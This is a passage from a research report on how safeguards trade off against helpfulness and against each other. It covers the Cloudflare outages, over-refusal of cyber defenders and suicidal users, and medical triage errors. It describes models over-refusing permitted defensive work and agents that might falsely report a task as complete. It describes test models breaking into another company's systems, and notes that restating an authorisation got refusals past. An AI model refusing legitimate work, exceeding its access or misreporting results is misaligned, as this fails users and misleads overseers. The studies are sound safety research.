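| Older traffic software | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors |
| Access, which checks logins to companies' applications | Rejected most new logins but kept existing sessions | Staff who were not already logged in could not get in |
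| Turnstile, which checks that a user is human | Did not load | Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel |
| Email Security | Lost one source of data about senders | It detected spam less accurately |

The newer traffic software failed closed. The older software is harder to classify because it still gave answers, but wrong ones. A website owner who had planned only for the detector to stop giving answers would not have been prepared for wrong ones.

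The Turnstile failure is the clearest safeguard conflict in the outage. A check meant to keep bots out of the control panel blocked customers who needed to change their settings because of the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, says that in both incidents the company's security systems kept its own staff from the tools they needed for the repair. The company still considers the strict controls right in general because they protect customers' data, but it plans to improve its emergency access procedures.

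Cloudflare's debugging systems, which automatically collect extra information about unexpected errors, also slowed the traffic that was still getting through. There were so many errors that processing them took computing power the traffic needed.

The engineers took time to find the cause. At first the database sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected an attack. They stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24, about three hours after the failures began. They then replaced it with an older file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

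The second outage, on 5 December, involved an off switch directly. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare had its firewall examine a larger part of each request. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on that tool, so the engineers disabled it with a "killswitch" designed to turn off faulty rules quickly.

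The killswitch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped that set, but then looked for its results, found none, and stopped with an error. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the fault had gone unnoticed for many years. The change reached the whole network within seconds and affected customers who had both the older traffic software and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

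The engineers followed the approved procedure to turn off a tool they didn't need at the time. An off switch is also software, and its past success is weak evidence that it will work on a kind of rule it has never been used on. Just 17 days earlier, Cloudflare had listed "more global kill switches" among its remedies for the November outage. Adding them may still be a good idea, but each new switch needs testing with every type of component it can disable.

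Cloudflare now plans to release configuration changes gradually, as it already does with new software, so that a bad change affects few customers before somebody notices. When a change defends against a new attack, however, a gradual release leaves the last customers exposed for longer. Cloudflare says that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. They might be necessary in cases like the December work on React, although the change that caused that outage was not the urgent one.

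### What protection goes when a service stops

After the outages, Cloudflare also decided that many of its systems should fail open. If a configuration file is damaged, the software will use an earlier good version or let traffic through without a bot score, and some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Failing open seems sensible for bot scores, since most websites would rather admit some bots for three hours than turn away everyone. It would be a bad choice for Access, where it could let strangers into companies' private applications. Even for bot scores, an attacker who can trigger the error can deliberately remove the check, as in MITRE's network switch example.

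An outage can also weaken protection outside the service that failed, because of the workarounds people use. During the November outage, organisations could try to get around Cloudflare by routing visitors straight to their own servers. This would bring their websites back, but without Cloudflare's firewall and bot detection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo the workarounds. Workarounds left in place can weaken security for months after a three-hour outage.

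An organisation can depend on an AI service for protection without realising it. Hugging Face discovered its intruder partly because language models separated the real signals in its security alerts from the daily noise. If a provider withdrew such a model, people would have to sort the alerts themselves and might miss the one that mattered. An organisation can find these dependencies by disconnecting the model in a drill and seeing what stops working. The Cloudflare outages are evidence that such dependencies exist, but both were accidents at one company, and neither post-mortem includes an estimate of how many attacks got through because a protection was missing.

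### Did misuse safeguards turn agents against their user?

In the cases so far, safeguards did harm by stopping someone from getting help. Siméon Campos, who works on AI safety, goes further, claiming that safeguards against misuse can make a model behave badly towards its own user. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, which Campos wrote as simeon_c (2026), calls this a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

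The essay is based on a single incident. Campos's co-founder, Davidad, was using AI agents that in effect told him "I'm afraid I can't do that", a line adapted from the computer that defies an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay leaves the details to an earlier post and includes no logs or comparison with a model without the safeguards. A refusal alone would not show misalignment, because an ordinary false alarm would look much the same to the user. Showing that the safeguards caused misalignment would require evidence that they made the agents do more than refuse, such as work against his instructions or hide what they were doing.

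Campos's causal explanation is conjecture. Campos points out that developers train models to resist persistent and sophisticated attempts to extract dangerous help, and argues that a human would have to be paranoid to resist so well. On this view, the training leaves the model with something like trauma, so it behaves irrationally whenever a task comes near a forbidden subject. Campos also suspects, but only weakly, that external filters could have a similar effect, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run. The comparison with humans is suggestive at best, because a model could learn to decline a class of requests without acquiring anything like a person's fear.

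OpenAI's July incident is a problem for the conjecture, because weakening the misuse safeguards did not prevent serious misalignment. The models had reduced refusals and no production classifiers, and they still broke into another company's systems. OpenAI attributes this to the models' extreme focus on solving the test they had been given. The incident doesn't refute Campos, since the models may have kept some effects of earlier refusal training, and misalignment can have several causes. But OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson, that it needs stronger protections during such tests.

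simeon_c recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters, while helping companies adopt AI for defence. For biological weapons, the essay would keep the outside filters but remove the safeguards trained into the model. It presents this as a best guess, says that the right policy probably lies between the extremes, and proposes three studies to test the idea.

One proposal would have AI companies count how many recent critical cyber incidents involved their models. OpenAI or Anthropic could double its own number to estimate the total for closed models. If that estimate exceeded half of all incidents, Campos would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into the models. The doubling assumes that the two companies have similar shares. The count also leaves out attacks that the safeguards prevented, which is a more serious problem. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts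 with closed models, the safeguards stop 90, and open models account for another eight successful attacks. Closed models then account for 10 of 18 incidents, or 56%, which is above the threshold. But removing the safeguards could raise the total from 18 to 108 if none of the blocked attackers had found another way to succeed.

Another study would give models prompts on subjects ranging from close to hacking to plainly unrelated, and measure how often the models act against the user. Campos predicts that the rate will rise steeply for prompts close to hacking. Such a rise would be worth knowing about, but safeguards might not be the cause, since tasks about breaking into computers may invite drastic actions whatever safeguards a model has.

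The remaining proposal deals with this by varying the safeguards. Researchers would compare models with reduced cybersecurity restrictions, such as Anthropic's Mythos, with publicly released ones, and run each with filters ranging from none to very strict. If the same prompts produced more harmful behaviour towards the user as the safeguards became stronger, that would support the conjecture. The comparison would also show whether trained refusals or outside filters were responsible, provided the models were otherwise alike.

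## Tests of refusals to people who need help

Models sometimes refuse people who need help, as they did with Hugging Face's responders. To estimate how often, researchers give several models many requests from people with a good reason to ask, then count the refusals. They have done this with requests from students defending computer networks and with posts by people who had thought about suicide. Tests of medical emergencies have mostly found advice that isn't urgent enough, rather than refusals.

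### Security defenders

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each with one prompt and one answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The competition authorised the students' work, so the study treats every refusal as a false alarm.

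| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a stated authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

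Claude refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Attack vocabulary can't fully explain these refusals, because system hardening, which is purely defensive work, had the highest refusal rate.

Surprisingly, students who said they were authorised were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers who lie about their purpose. This could be reasonable, because the published percentages imply that only about 6% of the students' prompts included such a statement. If attackers include one more often than that, it is evidence of an attack, even though some of the people making it are telling the truth.

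The study's figures are uncertain. The models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. The students also wrote their own prompts, so nobody assigned the attack vocabulary or the statements of authorisation at random, and students who used words like "payload" may have been asking for riskier things. In one published example, a student requests a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, which is an attack tool even when it is meant for training.

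Some of the groups are also very small. Based on the reported percentages, about 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary, and only about ten of those also stated an authorisation. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both, therefore represents about five refusals.

The method of counting probably made the rates too high. A program labelled an answer a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. The list included "I can't help", which is a fairly clear sign of refusal, but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are likely to appear in a helpful answer about malware. Three members of the team labelled 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program found refusals in 50%. The size of the error in the full set is unclear because the program found refusals in only about an eighth of all the exchanges, so the sample can't have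 been typical.

The team also had a model rewrite refused prompts to remove the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that group of prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But models often answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, so some of the refusals might have disappeared anyway. The paper has no control in which the team sent the original prompts again.

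A later experiment suggests that this is a serious concern. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models attacked the same vulnerable system after being told that the work was authorised penetration testing. If a model refused at the start, the control program repeated the authorisation once, and the model then complied in every case. Because every run included the authorisation, the experiment can't show whether it made a first refusal more or less likely. The results do suggest that a defender who gets a refusal should try again. A student can do that in seconds, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent might fail silently and report the task as complete.

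An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. The paper withdrew this figure because the supposed refusals were failures of an overloaded service. A defender gets no answer in either case, but weakening the model's safeguards would not fix an overloaded server.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' refusals depended almost entirely on the request and hardly at all on the system they were working in. It proposes that agents should always refuse offensive security work in government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems. This would make it harder to use an agent to attack a hospital, but it would also stop the hospital's own testers from using one to look for weaknesses. An exception for authorised testers would require a reliable way to verify who they are,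 which is impossible according to the paper.

The verified-access schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI run are an attempt at such an exception. Practitioners quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, complain that even after verification, models may answer a request fully one day and shorten the answer or refuse on another. None of this newer work includes a refusal rate for defenders' everyday requests, so the 12.2% figure is useful mainly as evidence that the problem existed in 2024.

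### People who disclose suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually isn't asking for anything dangerous, but the message may resemble a request for a suicide method. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models respond to such messages. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as about self-harm.

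Each model answered the posts under four conditions, in which the prompt included labels describing the post, a response protocol developed with clinicians, both, or neither. For the Reddit posts, the labels named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, they indicated only self-harm. This two-by-two design separates the effect of telling a model what it is reading from the effect of telling it how to respond.

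Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the answers without seeing which model or condition had produced them. It counted an answer as a refusal if the model explicitly declined, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered only generic sympathy. It also checked for 29 faults, including overlooking signs of suicide risk, recommending the wrong resources and agreeing with harmful beliefs. In the study, an answer counted as risky if it had at least one of these faults.

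Without labels or the protocol, most refusals came from a few models. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 20.9–28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.5–18.9% and GPT-4o-mini 3.3–7.0%. The other five models refused less than 3%.

Models that rarely refused could still give poor answers, as three of the models show on the Reddit posts.

| Condition | Phi-4-mini: refused / risky | Llama 3.1 8B: refused / risky | MedGemma 1.5 4B: refused / risky |
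|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.5% / 49.3% | 12.9% / 55.5% | 0.7% / 63.9% |
| Labels only | 18.6% / 59.4% | 1.2% / 71.8% | 0.5% / 62.6% |
| Protocol only | 10.7% / 5.2% | 1.4% / 2.6% | 0.3% / 5.0% |
| Both | 0.7% / 3.0% | 0.1% / 2.7% | 0.7% / 3.3% |

MedGemma, Google's medical model, almost never refused but had the highest share of risky answers of all eight models. A test that measured only refusals would have ranked it among the best.

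Labels made Llama much more willing to engage, but its answers became riskier. On the Reddit posts, risk rose significantly for four of the eight models and didn't fall significantly for any. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Labels reduced MedGemma's share of risky answers on the self-harm collection from 45.8% to 26.1%. But on the posts from X, the share of answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B that contained inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included unreliable or irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to seek emergency help.

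The protocol worked much better. If a person seems to be in crisis, it instructs the model to express concern, acknowledge the distress, and explain when to call emergency services. It also tells the model to give the US crisis line number, 988, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. For less serious cases, the protocol allows more practical help. Risk fell significantly in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset with the protocol alone, and it fell in all 24 when the model also had labels. The protocol also reduced refusals in the models that refused most, although Phi-4-mini still refused about a tenth of the Reddit posts until it had the labels too.

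Part of this improvement may come from overlap between the protocol and the scoring. The protocol tells models to respond to signs of suicide risk and to refer people to professionals, and the 29 faults include failures to do each of these. The protocol also limits crisis answers to about 150 words and forbids general advice, which leaves less room for mistakes. Clinicians helped validate the measures, but a model scored the answers, and the people who wrote the posts never saw them.

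The protocol describes its crisis answer as a bridge to human help, and most of that answer is a referral, so the result doesn't support letting chatbots act as counsellors. The answer differs from a refusal because the model first responds to what the person wrote and then asks a question that keeps the conversation open.

Complete answers of this kind seem rare without special instructions. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a test of chatbots' advice, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers that needed one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. An incomplete response may still help, for instance if it gives the crisis line but doesn't ask whether the person is alone.

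### Why a refusal can feel like abandonment

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States about their experience of refusals: 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals, including therapists, psychologists and peer support specialists.

Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Several interviewees had come to see the chatbot as a friend or ally before it refused them. One became angry and sad when it stopped talking to him, and said it felt like losing a friend. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared.

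A refusal can hurt more when someone is already in distress. One professional thought a hopeless person would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Another said that an answer that gave only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. On this account, the harm depends partly on how the chatbot behaved earlier. If it has been warm and personal for weeks, users expect that to continue, and a sudden standard message breaks that expectation.

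Referrals also depend on the person being able to use the service. One user feared that calling 988 could bring the police to her door. She had felt that the line invaded her privacy by checking her location on an earlier call. She also has a disability and found suggestions to take a walk outside upsetting. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help.

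The professionals knew that a referral could feel like rejection, but generally still preferred it. One argued that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret an AI's answer, so the principle of doing no harm favours handing the person over to a human. Another pointed out that a clinician in the room can observe someone's mood, which a chatbot can't. Therapists who break a client's trust, for example by calling the police, can also repair the relationship afterwards, which an AI might not be able to do.

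These reasons are strongest when a human is available soon. If the person won't call or can't get an appointment for two months, the chatbot may be their only source of help. Some of the professionals' suggestions fall between refusal and treatment. A chatbot could ask whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, as clinicians do to judge the danger. It could also give the person some control by offering a choice between a phone line and a text line, or check later whether they had contacted anyone.

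Users disagreed with the common assumption that gentle refusals are better. One of them preferred a blunt "I can't talk about that" to a soft change of subject, even though the blunt refusal had made her feel ashamed, because she could at least tell that she had set off a safeguard. She thought soft refusals disguise what is happening and make it harder to trust anything else the chatbot says.

The study can show why refusals hurt some people but not how many, because the volunteers chose to take part and the refusals they rated in the survey came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Even so, the average ratings were close to the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful (3.64 from users and 4.07 from professionals). Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term ones, which fits the account of the man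 who was angry at first and grateful later.

The law may limit how much developers can change these responses. Tang and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. An operator can comply with a warm message that keeps the conversation going, but a standard message is easier to defend in court.

### Medical emergencies and crisis banners

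The best-known test of AI advice in emergencies concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short medical cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

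ChatGPT Health never refused, but in 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Those 64 answers came from only four cases, which described two conditions, each with and without test results. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

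The "52% of emergencies" figure from these numbers therefore covers two conditions, and it may also depend on the format of the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the standard version of the same 60 cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the error rate was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. When the models had to choose one letter for the same rewritten cases, it was 21%.

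All the errors in the free answers were recommendations to see a doctor soon. Many told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar was high or they couldn't measure it. The scoring had no category for conditional advice, so these answers counted as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of them considered them safe, and doubted that the asthma cases were clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its errors came from the format, but they do show that small changes in advice can greatly change a figure like 52%.

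Ramaswamy's team also directly tested a safeguard, the banner with a link to 988 that ChatGPT Health can display when a user mentions suicide. The team wrote 14 suicidal cases, again with 16 versions of each, and the banner appeared for only four of the cases. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, even though the danger was the same. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

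These are misses by a single safeguard, and there is no evidence that another safeguard caused them. With or without the banner, ChatGPT Health advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the team considered acceptable. But the banner's inconsistency is worrying, because a developer who tested only the version without blood results would have thought it worked perfectly.

Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 fictional psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), the chatbots recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. A company faces the same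 trade-off when it chooses how readily a monitor should raise an alarm.

The team suspects that training models to be cautious contributes to this, but did not test it. If so, the caution probably saves some people and sends others to emergency departments that must also treat sicker patients. The team reduced this trade-off by adjusting each chatbot's thresholds between levels of urgency, which improved accuracy without more missed emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases.

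Results also vary between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk cases. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 of the answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

ChatGPT Health did not refuse any case on policy grounds, and judging by the records, neither did the 15 psychiatric chatbots. This is some evidence that refusals are not the main problem when people describe medical symptoms. However, both tests asked for a level of urgency, which encourages an answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues also sent their prompts directly to the models, while the apps people use may add filters. Neither test included the kind of question most likely to set off a misuse filter, such as one about a poison somebody has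 already swallowed.

### Answering part of a request

A model can respond to a risky request by withholding the dangerous part and helping with the rest, instead of refusing outright. If someone says they want to die and asks what dose of a medicine would kill them, the model should not give the dose. It can still take the distress seriously, ask whether they have already taken anything, urge them to call emergency services if so, and suggest that someone else look after the medicine for now.

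When a suicidal person asks about self-harm, refusing the dangerous part of the request protects them. Suicidal feelings can pass, so withholding a detail may save the life of someone who will later be glad it was withheld. Goel and colleagues also think that requests for self-harm instructions may call for firm limits, but argue that these limits need not apply to the person's account of their distress.

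Someone who is suicidal may need help and also be at risk from the dangerous detail. Checking identities can help with the defenders' problem, where the attacker and the defender are different people, but it would not solve this one. Neither would the earlier blocking threshold, which sorts requests into dangerous and harmless.

Even when a request is either harmless or dangerous, a partial answer can be the best choice. In the emergency example used to calculate that threshold, blocking a harmless request caused a harm of 50 and allowing a dangerous one caused a harm of 100. Suppose a partial answer reduces both harms to 10. It is then better than either a full answer or a refusal whenever the chance of danger is between 10% and 80%. Below 10%, the system should answer in full, and above 80% it should refuse. The numbers are invented, but they show that partial answers are most valuable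 when the model is unsure.

How well a partial answer works depends on whether the helpful part can be separated from the dangerous part. A responder who needs to know which passwords an intruder has stolen can get that from a model that won't write attack code. But the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, quoted by InternetUA, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A tester who has to do this needs the help with exploitation that a partial answer leaves out.

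There is little direct evidence on the effect of partial answers. The clinicians' protocol comes closest because it combined engagement and limits, and it greatly reduced measured risk. But the posts were mostly accounts of distress, not requests for instructions, so the models had little to withhold. A proper test would use messages that contain both distress and a request for instructions, and would measure separately whether the model withheld the dangerous detail and whether it helped with the rest.

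Partial answers can also be a form of over-caution. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which measured the effects of adding defences to models, counts both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as errors. One defence, Self-Defend, made Google's Gemma fully refuse more than half of a set of safe prompts that only sounded risky. Partial answers would be better than those refusals, but they would still withhold something the people asking could safely have had.

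A partial answer should also make clear that something is missing. The user who disliked soft refusals couldn't tell when the chatbot was leaving something out. A defender who mistakes an incomplete list of stolen passwords for a complete one could be worse off than one who gets a refusal and looks elsewhere.

### From a bad answer to an injury

None of these tests measured whether anyone came to harm. They used competition prompts, old social media posts, fictional patients and people's memories. A refusal harms someone only if the person needed the answer, would have acted on it, and did not get equivalent help elsewhere in time.

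People often don't act on advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of patients an AI tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may have correctly judged that the tool was wrong. In either case, the number of errors the tool made would not tell us how many people were injured.

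The review found no study that reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies were too small to rule out rare harm. Even if researchers had followed all 877 cases in one study and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300. At that rate, a product with millions of users could seriously harm thousands of them. The review also covers primary care tools, most of which are quite different from a chatbot that someone consults alone at night.

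The methods section of *Defensive Refusal Bias* describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have helped show whether refusals hurt the defenders' performance. The results section doesn't report the comparison. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because weaker teams might ask for help more often or word their prompts differently.

A future competition could provide better evidence by randomly assigning each team either an ordinary model or the same model with fewer cyber restrictions, then timing how long the team takes to remove the intruders. Organisers would need several competitions to get enough teams. A similar trial for suicidal users would be harder to justify, since no ethics board should approve a response that researchers expect to be harmful. The trial could instead compare two responses that clinicians consider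 acceptable, such as a brief referral and the longer protocol, and record how many people then contact a crisis line or a friend.

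## Experiments that combine defences on one model

Researchers can test whether one protection weakens another by training the same model with each protection alone and then with both. Szyller and Asokan (2022) established this method in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They trained more than 1,000 small image classifiers and found conflicts in three of the six pairs of protections they tested.

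### How private training erases a watermark

Three of the protections help an owner prove theft or unauthorised use. Watermarking trains a model to give chosen answers to a few odd inputs, which the owner can later try on a suspect model. Traceable training data contains faint alterations to some of the images, and a model trained on it does measurably better on the altered images than on the originals. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training images the same way the owner's model does, and it adds nothing to the model or the data.

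The other two protections change how a model learns. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can find out from the model about a single training record. Adversarial training trains the model on images altered to fool it, so that an attacker's alterations work less well. Pairing each of the three ownership checks with each of these two training methods gives the six pairs.

The clearest conflict is between watermarking and differential privacy. To watermark a model that recognises handwritten digits, the owner mixes 100 pictures of clothing into the training data and labels each with a random digit. No rule connects the pictures to the labels, so the model has to memorise them one by one. During training, each example shifts the model's parameters in some direction, and a shoe labelled "4" must cause a large shift because few other examples shift them the same way.

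Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model, then adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of a single shoe, but thousands of ordinary sevens still have an effect because they change the model in roughly the same way.

Formally, let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be datasets that are identical except for a single record, and let *C* be any collection of models that training might produce. A training method *T* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

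Pr[*T*(*D*₁) ∈ *C*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D*₂) ∈ *C*] + δ.

For the digits, Szyller and Asokan set ε to 3 and δ to one in a million. With these settings, adding a given record to the training data can raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e³ (about 20) times what it was without the record, plus one in a million.

The model gave 97% of the clothing pictures their assigned labels with watermarking alone, but only 36% when differential privacy was added. With both defences, it still classified 97% of the digits correctly, compared with 98% under differential privacy alone, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the damage to the watermark.

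Szyller and Asokan describe the watermark as destroyed, which is too strong for the digits. The model still matched 36 of the 100 random labels, while an unrelated model would match about 10. By the paper's formula, an unrelated model would match 36 by luck less than once in a hundred billion attempts, so an owner who tested an exact copy could still recognise it. The description fits CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, much better, because the model reproduced only 12% of the labels there, which is close to guessing.

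The results for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, include all three conflicts.

| Ownership check | Alone | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking: labels reproduced | 99% | 30% | 99%, but accuracy on attacked images falls from 69% to 51% |
| Traceable data: advantage on altered images (0.01 needed) | 0.191 | 0.11 | 0.000 |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works | Works |

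The mark in traceable data survives differential privacy because a tenth of the training images carry it and many of them push the model in the same direction. Adversarial training removes the mark completely. The mark consists of faint alterations that resemble the ones attackers use, and adversarial training replaces every image with an altered version, so the marked images no longer stand out.

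Combining adversarial training with watermarking leaves the watermark intact but makes the model less resistant to attack. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled images that make up the watermark lie close to ordinary images in the model's internal representation, which makes it easier for an attacker to find a small alteration to an image that changes the model's answer.

The count of three conflicts depends on the chosen thresholds. A pair counts as conflicting if, for example, watermark accuracy falls by more than 30 percentage points or accuracy on attacked images by more than 10. Dataset inference passes under any reasonable threshold, but it can produce false positives. When Szyller and Asokan trained separate models on two halves of CIFAR10, it wrongly identified the second model as a stolen copy of the first.

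Weakening one protection to save the other mostly failed. Exempting the watermark pictures from the privacy mechanism worked better, restoring the watermark to 97% on the digits and 67% on CIFAR10. The formal privacy guarantee then no longer covers all of training, though this may matter little if the exempt pictures contain no private data. A similar exemption did not resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

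### Predicting conflicts without training the models

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because eleven defences make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) therefore introduces Def\Con, a flowchart that uses a few facts about each of two defences to predict whether they will conflict.

Under an older rule, two defences were considered compatible exactly when they acted at different stages: before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues argue that this rule overlooks the reasons defences conflict. The first defence may rely on a weakness that the second removes. For example, a watermark is a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden link between a trigger and an answer, and many defences remove backdoors. Alternatively, the second defence may overwrite the changes the first made.

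For two defences at the same stage, the flowchart predicts a conflict if the second alters the whole model or all the data. For defences at different stages, it predicts a conflict if the first exploits a weakness that the second protects against. In all other cases, it predicts that the two are compatible.

On eight pairs from earlier research, the flowchart was right about seven. The older rule was right about four and missed all three real conflicts. Duddu and colleagues had refined the flowchart using earlier research, so their 30 new pairs are a fairer test. On the new pairs, the flowchart had a balanced accuracy of 86%, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting pairs, and the older rule had 36%.

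These 30 pairs leave out an important group of ten in which both defences act during training, such as differential privacy with adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues excluded them because combining such defences requires changing the methods or using them in non-standard ways. The tests also used only image classifiers.

The flowchart can also be right for the wrong reason. It predicts that watermarking and adversarial training conflict, on the grounds that adversarial training should suppress the watermark's backdoor. In Szyller and Asokan's results, the backdoor survived but the model's resistance to attack fell. An engineer who trusted the flowchart's reasoning might recheck the watermark, find it intact and miss the loss of resistance.

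A developer can redesign conflicting defences to work together instead of looking for compatible ones. For example, filters that remove poisoned training data may discard too many records from minority groups because those records look unusual. Researchers have corrected this by accounting for group membership when scoring how unusual a record is. Such solutions are usually specific to one pair and, according to Duddu and colleagues, have been hard to extend beyond two defences. Some pairs need no redesign. Differential privacy, for instance, limits the influence of unusual records, so it also gives some protection against poisoned ones.

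### One defence and nine risks

*From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong et al., 2025) introduced CrossRiskEval, a method for measuring how defending a model against one risk changes its other risks. The study applied it to 14 language models with built-in defences, covering 12 defence strategies. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters.

CrossRiskEval describes a model *M* by a list of nine risk scores,

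**R**(*M*) = (*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*₉),

where a higher score is worse. Three scores concern safety: toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Another three concern fairness: failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering questions that contain them. The privacy scores measure how far the model's judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it answers requests for private information, and how often it reveals real email addresses from a collection of messages from the energy company Enron.

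If *M_d* is the model after adding defence *d*, the effect of the defence is

Δ**R** = **R**(*M_d*) − **R**(*M*).

The study reports each change as a percentage of the original score and runs each test five times with different random seeds. It labels an effect a conflict if a risk the defence was not aimed at shows a statistically significant rise, meaning that a test gives less than a 5% probability of so large a difference by chance. A statistically significant fall is a synergy, and anything else is neutral.

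Counting the labels in all the results gives 53 conflicts, 10 synergies and 21 neutral effects.

| Defence against | Effect on | Conflicts | Synergies | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | Privacy | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety risks | Fairness | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfairness | Safety | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Unfairness | Privacy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
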